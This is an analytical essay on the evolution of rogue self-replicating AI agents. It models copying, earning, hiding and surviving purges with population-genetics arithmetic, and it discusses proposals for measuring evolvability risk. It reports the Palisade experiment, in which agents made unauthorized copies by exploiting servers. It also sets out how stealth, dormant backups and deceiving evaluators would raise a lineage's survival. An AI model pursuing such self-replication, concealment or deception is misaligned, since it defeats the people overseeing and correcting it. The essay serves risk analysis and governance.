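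In their July reply, Müller and colleagues cite newer evidence that AI systems have already replicated without explicit prompting and have made unauthorized copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities but argue that the abilities open the way to the ecosystem scenario. The claim about unauthorized copies rests on the Palisade experiment, in which the agents acted on instructions and on servers built for the purpose. The experiment showed that such copying is technically possible, but it did not produce a population that sustained itself, varied and competed.

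The PNAS paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals over a very long time, whereas humans have bred AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread them. They meant that the ways new animal diseases reach people were known before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have limited them.

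The two sides disagree less than the argument over Wuhan suggests. Boudry finds it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, through an accident or a malicious release, and would then be very hard to eradicate. He supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He objects to the precautionary principle, which he blames for harmful delays to nuclear power, genetically modified crops and a COVID-19 vaccine, but is open to regulation against catastrophic risks.

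He denies that feral AI would mean the end of the world. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. He also expects well-behaved AI systems to help track down the feral ones, and he adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct.

Boudry and Friederich themselves list most computer viruses as marginal Darwinian cases, because the viruses have no source of mutation and people usually have to write the next version. Decades of containing malware that hardly evolves are therefore weak evidence of how well defenders would contain software that does evolve, particularly if it could also rewrite itself deliberately. Well-behaved AI on the defenders' side is a better reason for confidence, as long as defenders have more computing power and the feral agents are not much more capable.

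### Measurable thresholds

How close is too close? Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until someone turns it into measurements. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks at the whole agent system as well as the model inside it. Assessors would check whether the system can

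- replicate or start new instances on its own;
- pass on prompts, memories, tools, code or weights;
- vary by rewriting, retraining or merging its parts;
- come under selection, for instance through rewards, market performance or success at evasion;
- reach the outside world through browsers, cloud services or robots.

The middle three items are close to Lewontin's conditions, and the other two concern the means of self-copying. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, an agent that rewrites its own prompt, skills and memory while it runs, to show why the assessment is urgent. They would require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for prompts, memories and merged models, give each variant a signature that the developer can revoke, and test shutdown under unfamiliar conditions before release. They would also bar agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves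 without supervision.

These rules would make it easier to notice an ecosystem scenario approaching, but Rana and Singh give no numerical thresholds. Much heritable persistence is harmless, such as when an office assistant saves notes for its next session. Assessors could try to estimate quantities based on Godfrey-Smith's scales, such as how strongly the copying rates of parent and offspring agents correlate, or how much of the difference between agents disappears when they run on identical machines. These measurements would have to come from confined test populations, because an escaped agent would not keep records for auditors.

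### Whether an escaped model would keep its training

A reader commenting on Boudry's essay observed that feral dogs, unlike wild animals, still carry the genes that earlier breeders selected, so they wag their slightly curled tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. The reader argued that AI might go feral but that no AI is wild, so a model bred for docility should keep much of that docility even after going feral.

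Animal studies support this for some traits. Feral pigs in the Galápagos have relative brain sizes about 30% smaller than those of wild boars, a mark of domestication, according to *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*. Australian feral pigs have not regained wild boars' brain size in 200 years, but dingoes, descended from dogs that went feral thousands of years ago, have larger brains than comparable domestic dogs. *Getting Back to Nature* suggests that other feral populations may have lacked the genetic variation or the time to regain larger brains.

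Friendliness seems to be less durable. *How (and why) languages became more complex as we evolved more prosocial* reports that feral animals tend to lose prosocial behavior, among other traits. *Genomic regions under selection in the feralization of the dingoes* notes that the dingo's hunting and social behavior is closer to the wolf's than to the dog's. Part of the change comes from upbringing, though. People can tame feral cats and horses, and *What do we owe feral animals?* reports that the tamed animals' offspring then become ordinary domestic animals.

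A model's training is stored in its weights, so an exact copy needs no upbringing. An escaped model might therefore keep its trained traits more faithfully than a feral dog keeps its bred ones, as long as it copied itself unchanged. It could also lose them much more abruptly. The developer's instructions might not be copied with the weights, and an agent could retrain a copy in ways that weakened its restraints. If it installed a different model, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the Palisade experiment, none of its own training would pass to the copy.

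Once copies differed, selection would gradually remove only traits that reduced copying. Politeness could last indefinitely, while a habit of stopping whenever a person objected probably would not. Selection could favor or remove other traits, depending on how the agents got their hardware. Honesty would hinder an agent that stole computing time, but it might help one that had to retain paying customers.

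## What fitness means for an agent that must pay for its copies

In the toy population of theorem provers, the fitter type was easy to identify because it multiplied faster than the other. Those agents paid nothing to run, but a rogue agent would have to rent or steal its hardware and might lose it at any time. *Fitness* here means the long-run rate at which a type of agent multiplies in a given environment. This definition doesn't specify what to count or how long a run to consider.

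### Copies, files and processors

Suppose one lineage runs a small model on 600 machines with one processor each and keeps 700 sets of its weights on disks. Another runs a large model on 100 machines with eight processors each and keeps 5,000 sets. The first has six times as many running copies. The second has a third more computing power and about seven times as many stored sets of weights. It is realistic for a lineage to store many more copies than it runs, given how much hardware Air and colleagues think the most capable models may need.

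For natural selection, running copies matter most, because only they can make more. A stored set of weights is like a seed, and it should count only in proportion to its chance of running again. Someone worried about what the agents could do would probably look first at computing power instead.

Biologists have similar difficulties. Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) note in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* that when a yeast cell divides, the event is a birth if one counts cells and growth if one counts colonies. They recommend using rates of birth, death and growth to work out how each lineage fares in the long run. All three counts of an AI lineage rise at the same rate while its proportions stay the same. They diverge if, for example, the lineage switches to a smaller model and so runs more copies on the same hardware.

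### Paying for the next copy

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-supporting agent whose expected revenue must cover the cost of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, making payments and retrying failed work. The agent keeps a reserve for bad periods, and once its savings pass a "replication budget" it rents another machine and installs a copy of itself. The lineage persists if new copies start faster than outsiders can shut them down.

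Qu and colleagues cite one agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite the developer of another model, who reported running costs of about a dollar an hour in some configurations, or $168 a week. An agent with those earnings and costs would clear $32 a week. To give each copy four weeks' running costs in advance, it would have to save for 21 weeks. On the Remote Labor Index, which Qu and colleagues also cite, the best agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects, but that result is from 2025 and models have improved a great deal since.

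An agent can also spend its savings on something other than more copies. METR's *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) lists faster computation, fine-tuning, better surrounding software and more advanced successors. Animals and plants face a comparable choice, and *life-history theory* is the study of how they divide limited resources among growth, survival and reproduction. For example, some salmon spawn once and die, while an elephant bears a calf every few years.

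### Copying now, earning first or staying hidden

The central formula of life-history theory is the Euler–Lotka equation:

1 = Σ e^(−rx) l(x) m(x)

Here l(x) is the chance that a new agent is still running at age x, and m(x) is the number of copies it makes at that age. Adding up their product over all ages gives the expected number of copies an agent makes in its lifetime, which biologists call R₀. The equation multiplies each age's contribution by e^(−rx), so later copies count for less when the population is growing, because each is a smaller share of a larger total. The population's growth rate is the value of r that makes the weighted sum equal one.

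*The Importance of Population Growth and Regulation in Human Life History Evolution* (Baldini, 2015) gives a simple example with two types that each have two offspring in a lifetime of two seasons. The first type has one offspring each season, and the second has both in its last season. Starting from one newborn of each type, the first type has 144 members after ten seasons and the second has 32. After thirty seasons, the first type makes up 99% of the population.

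An agent that waits to copy itself can outcompete one that copies early, because waiting can lead to more copies or a better chance of surviving to make them. In the invented figures below, each agent makes all its copies at one time and then shuts down, which keeps the arithmetic short. For such an agent, r is the logarithm of the expected number of copies, divided by the agent's age in weeks when it copies itself.

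| Policy | Age at copying | Chance of lasting that long | Copies made | Expected copies (R₀) | Growth rate (r) per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy now | 1 week | 60% | 2 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| Earn first | 4 weeks | 50% | 6 | 3.0 | 0.27 |
| Stay hidden | 12 weeks | 90% | 8 | 7.2 | 0.16 |

Agents that earn first multiply fastest, by about 32% a week. Hidden agents leave more than twice as many copies per lifetime but take three times as long, and even the hasty agents multiply slightly faster than they do.

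All this assumes that the population is growing. If a security campaign makes it shrink, r is negative and e^(−rx) is greater than one, so late copies count for more than early ones. An agent that waits until the campaign is over may do better than one that copies itself during it.

### When cheap hardware runs out

In the 1960s the ecologist Robert MacArthur, later with E. O. Wilson, distinguished selection in empty environments from selection in crowded ones. The names come from the logistic equation for a population of size N:

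dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

A population grows at rate r while it is small and levels off at K, the number of individuals the environment can support. *r-selection* acts on populations that are nearly always growing and favors fast multiplication. *K-selection* acts on populations near their limit and favors individuals that compete well.

Which of the three policies wins may change when free machines become scarce. Suppose that many new copies never find a machine to run on, while established agents keep theirs. A population of agents that earn first stops growing when one new copy in three finds a machine. At that point, an agent that copies at once leaves 0.4 successors on average and a hidden agent leaves 2.4, so hidden agents spread. They keep spreading until only about one new copy in seven finds a machine. By then, an agent that earns first leaves only 0.4 successors on average, so that type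 is dying out.

This reversal depends on which agents crowding hurts. If rivals can take over an occupied machine as easily as a free one, crowding adds the same risk for agents of every age. This lowers every policy's growth rate by the same amount, so earning first still wins. *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence* (Dańko, Burger and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that R₀ is the right measure of fitness if crowding reduces births or the survival of the young, and r is the right measure if crowding raises the death rate equally at all ages. Which measure suits rogue agents would therefore depend largely on whether an installed agent could lock others out of its machine.

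Biologists became disillusioned with r- and K-selection for related reasons. The theory dominated the study of life histories from the late 1960s through the 1970s but had lost favor by the early 1980s, according to Reznick, Bryant and Bashey (2002) in *r- and K-Selection Revisited*. Dańko and colleagues trace part of the trouble to the ecologist Eric Pianka, who listed small size, rapid development and early reproduction as typical of r-selected species and assigned the opposite traits to K-selected ones. But small, fast-breeding organisms can also evolve in stable populations if death rates are high. The logistic equation is too vague to predict which traits will evolve, because it does not specify whether crowding reduces births or increases deaths.

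Fast growers don't always do badly in crowded conditions. Wei and Zhang (2019), in *Environment-dependent pleiotropic effects of mutations on the maximum growth rate r*, estimated r and K for over 7,000 yeast genotypes in nine growth media. In six media, genotypes that grew faster tended to reach smaller final populations. In the other three, where growth was generally slower, faster genotypes tended to reach larger ones. Wei and Zhang explain this by the food cells need to stay alive. Fast growth uses food less efficiently, but a cell that divides slowly uses more food on upkeep for each new cell it produces, and this matters more when growth is slow. An agent that pays rent by the hour has the same kind of upkeep, so quick copying could also be the economical choice where earnings are low.

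In Baldini's more general account of crowding, selection under certain conditions, including a stable population size, favors whichever type could maintain the largest population by itself, because that type can still grow at a density where the others shrink. The equivalent among agents that rent their hardware would be the type that can still break even at the highest price. If one type can pay up to $2 an hour and another up to $3, the first might grow faster while machines cost $1, but it would decline once they cost $2.50. Rogue agents would probably be too small a part of the hardware market to raise the price much. They would be more likely to run short of poorly defended machines, or of customers for whatever work they sold.

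A purge would free hardware and might bring back the advantage of speed. In the simplest case given by Smith and colleagues, r is the birth rate minus the death rate, and R₀ is the birth rate divided by the death rate. An agent that makes 0.2 copies a week with a 0.1 weekly risk of removal leaves two copies in an average lifetime, so its R₀ is 2. An agent that makes 0.4 copies a week with a 0.2 weekly risk has the same R₀, but its population grows twice as fast after a purge. Repeated purges could therefore select for agents that copy quickly despite a higher risk of removal, unless those are the agents that each purge catches.

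### Shocks that hit every copy at once

So far each agent's luck has been independent of the others'. But a security patch could close the hole through which a whole lineage spread, or a cloud company could shut all of the lineage's accounts on the same day. Suppose that in nine periods out of ten on average, type A agents double in number and type B agents grow 1.6-fold. In the other periods, a shock hits every machine, and type A keeps 1% of its copies while type B, which has spent more on backups and concealment, keeps half.

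| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Growth factor in a good period | 2 | 1.6 |
| Growth factor in a bad period | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Arithmetic mean of the factors | 1.80 | 1.49 |
| Mean log growth | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Geometric mean of the factors | 1.18 | 1.42 |
| Copies per original agent after nine good periods and one bad | 5 | 34 |

Type A has the higher arithmetic mean but loses. Populations grow by multiplication, so the size after ten periods is the starting size times ten growth factors, and one very small factor can undo many large ones. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

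ln N(t) = ln N(0) + ln W₁ + ln W₂ + … + ln W_t

where W₁ is the growth factor in the first period, and so on. Over many periods the average of these logarithms settles at its expected value. The long-run growth rate is therefore the mean log growth, and raising e to that power gives the geometric mean. Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, give this derivation and show that it also works when generations overlap. The difference between the two types' log growth, 0.19 per period, determines how quickly B takes over.

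The result would be different if shocks struck machines independently. In a large population, about a tenth of type A's copies would then be hit in each period, its population would grow 1.80-fold each time, and type A would win. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* makes the same distinction between risks that a population shares and risks that individuals face separately. Using many hosting companies would protect a lineage from the closure of one of them, but not from a scanner that recognized the weights, since identical copies have the same weaknesses wherever they run.

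*Bet-hedging* means accepting a lower arithmetic mean to get a higher geometric mean. The classic example is a desert plant whose seeds do not all sprout in the same year. *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* describes the biologist Dan Cohen's model of this. Seeds that sprout in a good year produce many more seeds, those that sprout in a bad year produce none, and dormant seeds have some chance of surviving until the next year. If every seed sprouted every year, the first drought would wipe out the lineage.

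Type A could hedge in the same way. Suppose each copy has a one-in-five chance of spending each period as a stored file, which cannot multiply but is safe from the shock. The lineage then grows 1.8-fold in good periods and keeps about 21% of its copies in bad ones. Its arithmetic mean falls from 1.80 to 1.64, but its mean log growth rises from 0.16 to 0.37, slightly above type B's. Stored weights can therefore contribute substantially to fitness, as long as a running copy, a scheduled program or a person can restart them.

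The geometric mean is a poor guide to short runs. Ten periods will pass without a shock 35% of the time, and then each original type A agent will have 1,024 copies and each type B agent about 110. If hardware were limited, type A might already have crowded out type B. After a hundred periods, the chance that type A is ahead falls to about 6%, if both types still exist. Small lineages can also die out in a single shock. If each type A copy has a 1% chance of surviving a shock, a lineage of 50 will more likely than not lose every copy, and a type with no copies left cannot recover, whatever its average growth rate.

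In *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) examined this difference between growth and survival by simulating populations that started with 100 individuals and shrank by about 5% per generation in the long run. Among populations with the same geometric mean growth, those whose growth varied more were more likely to last 100 generations, because a lucky run could keep them going. A shrinking lineage might likewise last longer by taking more risk.

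### What a replication maximizer would maximize

In the example with plenty of hardware, an agent that copied itself as much and as soon as it could would lose to agents that earned money before copying, and in the crowded example it would lose to hidden agents. If disasters hit many machines at once, it would probably lose to agents that kept some resources in reserve. Immediate copying is the fittest policy only in some conditions, mainly when hardware is plentiful, waiting brings little benefit, and disasters are mild or hit machines separately.

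The phrase "replication-maximizing" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies what to count, by what date and in which environment. It could naturally mean that an agent's final goal is the largest expected number of copies. Such an agent would choose to behave like type A, whose expected number of copies over ten periods is about 359 per original agent, compared with 54 for type B. Type A's expected number is high because of the minority of cases in which no shock arrives. In most cases, the agent would have fewer copies than one that behaved like type B.

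A gambler who stakes everything on each favorable bet has the highest expected wealth but will almost certainly go broke. The Kelly criterion sets the size of each bet to maximize the long-run growth rate, and *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* compares it with geometric-mean fitness. When agents face shared shocks, selection favors those that behave as if they followed this rule, whatever their goals. For example, an agent that wanted only to keep a long mathematical project alive would have good reason to hold reserves and store backups, and it might outgrow an agent that cared only about the number of its copies.

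Autzen and Okasha conclude that no definition of fitness, even the long-run growth rate, is correct in all circumstances, because the choice depends on the question and on how the population lives. Still, the examples show that an agent can put too many of its resources into copying itself, so the claim that replication-favoring goals will dominate needs qualification.

Having to pay for copies would do little to help people remove rogue agents. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts that selection would favor efficient earning and resistance to interference, as well as the stealth discussed earlier. A lineage that grew slowly, saved money and left dormant copies on many machines would be harder to eradicate than one that spread as fast as it could.

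## How fast replication-favoring variants take over

Type B in the toy population of theorem provers went from 1% to 99% in 32 rounds because it grew a third faster than type A in every round and started with ten of the first thousand agents. But a real variant might copy itself only 1% faster than its rivals, and it would start as a single agent, perhaps among thousands.

### From one in 10,000 to 99%

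Suppose that copies always belong to their parent's type. If type B's numbers grow by a factor W_B in each generation and type A's by a factor W_A, the ratio of B to A grows by a factor of W_B ÷ W_A. Taking logarithms turns this repeated multiplication into addition:

ln(B/A after t generations) = ln(B/A at the start) + s × t

where s = ln W_B − ln W_A

The *selection coefficient* s is the difference between the two types' logarithmic growth rates per generation. For the theorem provers it is ln(4/3), or about 0.29.

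When type B makes up one agent in 10,000, the ratio is 1 to 9,999 and its logarithm is −9.2. At 99%, the ratio is 99 to 1 and the logarithm is 4.6. The logarithm therefore has to rise by 13.8, which takes 13.8 ÷ s generations. A generation here is the average time from an agent's installation to the installation of its copies.

| Selection coefficient (s) | Generations | If a cycle takes a day | If a cycle takes a month |
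|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,380 | 3.8 years | 115 years |
| 0.1 | 138 | 4.5 months | 11.5 years |
| 0.5 | 28 | 4 weeks | 2.3 years |

The starting share matters much less than s. A variant that began as one agent in a million would need only a third more generations to take over. With s = 0.1, the variant reaches 1% of the population after 46 generations, half after 92 and 99% after 138. For most of the first third of the takeover, someone who inspected a hundred random agents would probably find none of the new type.

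Some biologists define s as the proportion of extra offspring and use ln(1 + s) in place of s. *Population genetics of cancer cell clones* does this for rival lines of tumor cells. The two definitions give nearly the same result when s is small. For a variant with 50% more offspring, ln(1 + s) is 0.41, so the variant needs 34 generations instead of the 28 calculated with s = 0.5.

Biologists have watched takeovers of this kind in bacteria. *Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment* traced one mutation in *E. coli* through frozen samples. None of 51 bacterial clones carried it at generation 500, 14 of 31 did at generation 1,000, and 29 of 30 did at generation 1,500. The last two samples imply that the selection coefficient, s, was roughly 0.007 per generation.

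### When the advantage changes

Growth rates can be measured per week instead of per generation, as long as they are compared by subtraction. In the earlier comparison of copying policies, agents that earned money first had a logarithmic growth rate of 0.27 a week, and agents that copied at once had a rate of 0.18. If one agent that earned first started among 10,000 that copied at once, its descendants would make up 99% of the population after about 150 weeks, provided hardware stayed plentiful. In *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, Chevin (2010) criticizes the many experimenters who report the ratio of two growth rates, because only the difference determines the speed. A type growing at 0.04 a week replaces one growing at 0.02 as fast as a type growing at 0.52 replaces one growing at 0.50.

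The straight-line rise of the logarithm also requires s to stay constant. In one of Chevin's simulations, two types grow at different rates but stop growing at the same population size, and s falls to zero as the environment fills up. Agents whose only advantage was occupying free machines faster might lose it in the same way. The advantage can also depend on how common a type is. For example, a variant that relied on taking machines from ordinary agents would have fewer targets as it spread.

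Shocks can also change which variants are favored. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a companion to *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (discussed below), simulates six types of AI with different degrees of alignment with humans over 200 AI generations. The fully self-directed type disappeared at the first shock, and a run of shocks then temporarily favored the more strongly aligned types. Anyone who checked the population early would have misjudged which type would prevail.

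### Surviving the first generations

A variant that starts as a single agent may die out even if it copies itself more than others on average, because its first host may shut down before it has made a copy. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated the chance that one favorable variant founds a lasting line. *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* (Bürger, 2026) states that the calculation assumes a stable population, in which an ordinary individual leaves one successor on average, while the variant leaves 1 + s. The number of successors each individual actually leaves follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent chance events.

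Let π be the chance that the line survives. It dies out only if the line of every successor dies out, and for Poisson numbers this gives

1 − π = e^(−(1+s)π)

For small s the solution is close to π = 2s, but this approximation fails for large advantages. At s = 0.5 it gives 100%, while the equation gives 58%. A variant with a 1% advantage survives about 2% of the time, and one with a 10% advantage about 18% of the time. These odds are low because even an agent that leaves 1.1 successors on average has a one-in-three chance of leaving none. Most of the extinction risk comes early. By Bürger's bound, a line with a 10% advantage that survives about 22 generations has at least a 90% chance of lasting.

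A favored variant is less likely to survive when luck makes the number of successors vary widely between agents. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of the formula, in which the chance of survival is 2s divided by the variance in the number of offspring, where s is the variant's advantage. Suppose nine agents in ten leave no successors, and the tenth finds a poorly defended cluster and leaves ten. The variance is then 9, and a variant with a 10% advantage survives only about 2% of the time.

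A new variant is more likely to persist when the population is growing. If the theorem provers' numbers of successors followed a Poisson distribution, a lone type B agent, with two successors on average, would start a lasting line 80% of the time, and a lone type A agent 58% of the time. New variants of almost any kind would therefore have a good chance of persisting while hardware was plentiful, though many would remain rare.

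The total time to a takeover also includes the wait for a suitable variant. Suppose a stable population of 10,000 agents makes 10,000 new copies per generation, and one copy in 100,000 has a changed goal that gives it a 10% advantage. Such a copy appears every ten generations on average, and 18% of them survive, so the average wait for one that survives is nearly 60 generations. If these changes were a hundred times rarer, as they might be when agents copy their files exactly, the average wait would be about 5,700 generations, or 16 years at one generation a day. The takeover itself would still take about 138 generations.

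In small populations, luck can outweigh selection. This random change in a population's makeup is *genetic drift*, and population geneticists have long used a formula by Gustave Malécot and Motoo Kimura to calculate its effects. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, state it for populations of constant size. It gives these chances that a single new variant will eventually replace everyone else:

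| Variant | Population of 50 | Population of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% advantage | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| No difference | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| 1% disadvantage | 1.2% | Practically zero |

Selection outweighs drift when s is well above 1 ÷ 2Nₑ. Nₑ is the *effective population size*, which is usually smaller than the number of individuals because some leave far more offspring than others. The first rogue populations would presumably be small, and a few agents might make most of the copies, so chance could determine which goals a population had when it began to expand.

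Joshi and colleagues also show that a variant's odds improve if it increases the number of individuals the environment can support. For instance, an agent that published a way to run its model with less compute would benefit its rivals too, but the added capacity could help its own line survive the early generations, when it is most at risk of dying out.

### Several variants at once

If favorable variants arise often, the next one starts to spread before the last has finished. Desai and Fisher analyze this case in *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, for organisms that copy themselves without mixing their genes. Let N be the population size, U the chance that a new copy carries a favorable change, and s the reproductive advantage that change gives. A surviving variant needs about ln(Ns) ÷ s generations to become common. If N × U is much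 smaller than 1 ÷ ln(Ns), each takeover ends before the next begins, and doubling the population doubles the pace of adaptation.

In larger populations, most of the favorable variants never take over. In a population of a million agents, with one favorable change per 100,000 copies and an advantage of 0.01 per change, ten favorable variants appear in each generation. One variant every five or ten generations avoids dying out by chance while it is still rare, but it then needs about 900 generations to become common. Most of these survivors lose to agents that have already accumulated several improvements. By Desai and Fisher's approximation, the average growth rate then rises about 1/26 as fast as it would if each variant could take over without competition from others. A population of ten million agents would adapt only about 25% faster than one of a million.

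This interference slows each variant, but it doesn't necessarily protect the original goals. If all the competing variants favor replication, together they displace the original type at least as fast as any one of them would alone. But if an agent with the original goals discovers a much better way into servers, its lineage could outgrow variants that merely favor replication. The original goals would then spread along with the discovery, an effect biologists call hitchhiking. A goal's success would therefore depend partly on which lineage happened to make the next technical discovery.

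### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

The arithmetic so far assumes that copies resemble their parents. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s, drops this assumption. It applies to the average value of any measurable trait z:

change in average z = Cov(w ÷ w̄, z) + average of (z′ − z)

Here w is an agent's fitness, measured as its number of successors, and w̄ is the population's average fitness. The first term, the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, measures the effect of selection. It is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more successors. In the second term, z′ is the average trait value among an agent's successors. This term measures how much successors differ from their parents in the trait, weighting each parent by its number of successors.

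To track a goal, let z be 1 for agents that have it and 0 for the rest, so the average of z is the goal's share of the population. Suppose type B, which has the replication-favoring goal, keeps its usual advantage over type A, but one in ten of its successors reverts to type A. Selection raises B's share and reversion lowers it, and the two balance when B makes up 60% of the population. If a quarter or more revert, type B dies out despite its faster copying.

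Choosing fitness itself as the trait gives a result that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930 as the "fundamental theorem of natural selection". The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so if successors exactly match their parents,

change in average fitness = Var(w) ÷ w̄

A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness never falls. If half the population is type A, with a fitness of 1.5, and half is type B, with a fitness of 2, the variance is 0.0625 and the average rises from 1.75 to about 1.79. The average stops rising when B has replaced A, because no variance remains.

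Harmful changes in copying can reverse the result. If a fault halves the fitness of one successor in ten, the second term subtracts about 0.09. Selection still adds 0.04 by increasing the share of better copiers, but the population's average fitness falls from 1.75 to 1.70.

Biologists argued for decades over what Fisher meant by his theorem. He considered it exact and general, but as a statement about the total change in average fitness it holds only under narrow assumptions, according to *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015). Price explained that Fisher had described only part of that change. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) identifies this part as the effect of selection on gene frequencies when each gene's average effect on fitness stays fixed. The rest includes anything that changes those average effects, such as crowding. Among rogue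 agents, a better copier could keep displacing its rivals even as a growing shortage of hardware lowered every agent's fitness.

### Survival of the flattest

Errors in copying can also change which type wins. Imagine one agent that leaves 2 copies per generation, 40% of which don't work, and another that leaves 1.5 copies, 5% of which don't work. The first leaves 1.2 working copies and the second about 1.43, so the second spreads faster. Biologists call this kind of advantage "survival of the flattest", after a picture in which height represents fitness and horizontal position represents design. The first agent is on a tall, narrow peak, where any small change sharply reduces fitness, while the second is on a lower plateau, where most changes do little harm.

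Which design wins depends on the error rate. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* describes a critical rate above which a population can no longer stay on the higher fitness peak but can still stay on the flatter one. Experiments on viruses provide some support. According to *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, exposing RNA viruses to chemicals that raise their error rates creates strong selection for resistance, and tolerance of mutations is one possible form of it. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* re-examines a test in which slower but more robust self-copying programs won at high mutation rates.

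Agents that heavily edit their successors might face the same trade-off. An agent whose copying depends on a long, delicate set of instructions could lose to a cruder agent that still works after careless edits. A strong commitment to replication would help little if the edits that produced it often broke the copy.

### Harris's tree of designs

Random mutation poorly describes an AI that designs its own successor. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris of University College London replaces it with the one-way tree mentioned earlier. Each point on the tree is a program, and each branch leads to a successor that the program has a fixed probability of designing. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that humans allocate to its successors.

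On this tree, a program with lower fitness can have more descendants in the long run if its successors are fitter. Suppose program P has a fitness of 3 but designs only successors with a fitness of 1, while program Q has a fitness of 1 and a line of successors with a fitness of 2. After one generation, each original copy of P has three descendants and each original copy of Q has one. After ten generations, P still has three per original copy, while Q has 512.

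Harris defines a program's *lineage exponent* as the value that Z(t)^(1/t) approaches as t grows, where Z(t) is the size of the program's lineage after t generations, per original copy. The exponent is the geometric mean over generations of the lineage's average fitness, and it is 1 for P and 2 for Q. A descendant can never have a larger exponent than its ancestor, because the descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's. Branches with a smaller exponent than the first program may do well for a while, but their share of the population eventually shrinks to nothing.

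Average fitness need not rise. Harris's simplest example is a tree with no branches, in which every program designs exactly one possible successor. The fitnesses of successive programs could be 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on toward zero. All programs alive at any moment are identical, so selection cannot act and the covariance in the Price equation is always zero. Harris finds it odd that a self-designing AI would make worse successors, but notes that a temporary loss of fitness might be necessary for later success.

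Average fitness cannot decline permanently if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a *locked* copy, which has the same fitness and only ever makes further locked copies. Average fitness then approaches the highest value that any program on the tree can reach. The proof uses a fitness level slightly below this maximum. Locked lines above that level grow faster than it forever, while the rest of the population falls behind because it keeps losing a fraction of its offspring to locked lines. If programs instead have a chance η of producing a successor that is at least as fit but not necessarily locked, average fitness can keep fluctuating, and its geometric mean is guaranteed only to stay above η times the maximum in the long run.

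To be locked, an agent must copy its files exactly and also stop making changes, because an exact copy of an agent that redesigns its successors will redesign its own. Its fitness must also stay the same, which is unlikely if defenders keep patching the weaknesses it depends on. Harris proves where the population ends up, but not how many generations that takes.

Harris's result on deception follows from the same theorem. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving its human evaluators, and successors inherit them independently. If fitness is bounded and the locking condition holds, both parts approach their maximum. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3, the population approaches 13, because a program with less of either loses to one with more. Harris assumes no trade-off between the two, so the result would weaken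 if deceptive programs were worse at designing capable successors. He suggests basing reproduction on automated tests of performance. AIs might still find ways to cheat the tests, but selection would no longer specifically reward deceiving people.

Rogue agents would get their computing power without human permission, so that remedy would not work on them. Their fitness would also change as the population grew, whereas Harris gives each program a fixed fitness and leaves out communication, coalitions and merged code. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes current language models as essentially helpful but warns that copies that can reproduce and vary independently could evolve values that conflict with human ones.

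### Learning and deliberate search

Selection among fixed types is slow compared with learning. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) simulate a population after an environmental change has made its usual behavior inferior, with one individual in 10,000 already behaving in the new best way. Selection alone takes about 145 generations to eliminate 99% of the growth lost to the wrong behavior. This falls to 22 generations if individuals also learn, closing a tenth of the gap in each generation and passing the improvement on, and to 6.2 if they also generate and test one variant of themselves per generation. These numbers come from chosen parameters, not from observations of AI. Learning speeds up progress only toward whatever target the agents use to judge improvements. When Lo and Zhao give them a wrong target, agents that search more reach it sooner, and selection corrects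 the population at a rate set by the remaining difference in growth. A rogue lineage whose agents judged their successors by how many theorems they proved might likewise become very good at proving theorems within a few generations. If that slowed its growth only slightly, selection would take a long time to replace it with a lineage whose agents valued copying.

### What anyone has measured

| Quantity | Effect on the time needed | Evidence on AI agents |
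|---|---|---|
| Selection coefficient (s) | Ten times the advantage means a tenth of the generations | Some models copy themselves more reliably than others; no measurement for goals |
| Length of a copying cycle | Calendar time rises in proportion | Under an hour per copy on undefended servers; unknown elsewhere |
| Rate at which copying produces replication-favoring variants | Sets the wait before a takeover can begin | None |
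| Effective population size | Determines whether selection outweighs luck | None, since no self-sustaining population is known |

The measurements of copying success reflect agents' skill rather than their final goals. In the Palisade experiment, two of the Qwen models had success rates of 33% and 19%. If every agent made one attempt per cycle and kept running, s would be about 0.11, and the better copier would go from one in 10,000 agents to 99% of them in about 120 cycles. For two agents with the same skills but different final goals, s could be much smaller, or zero if both made copies as a means to their goals.

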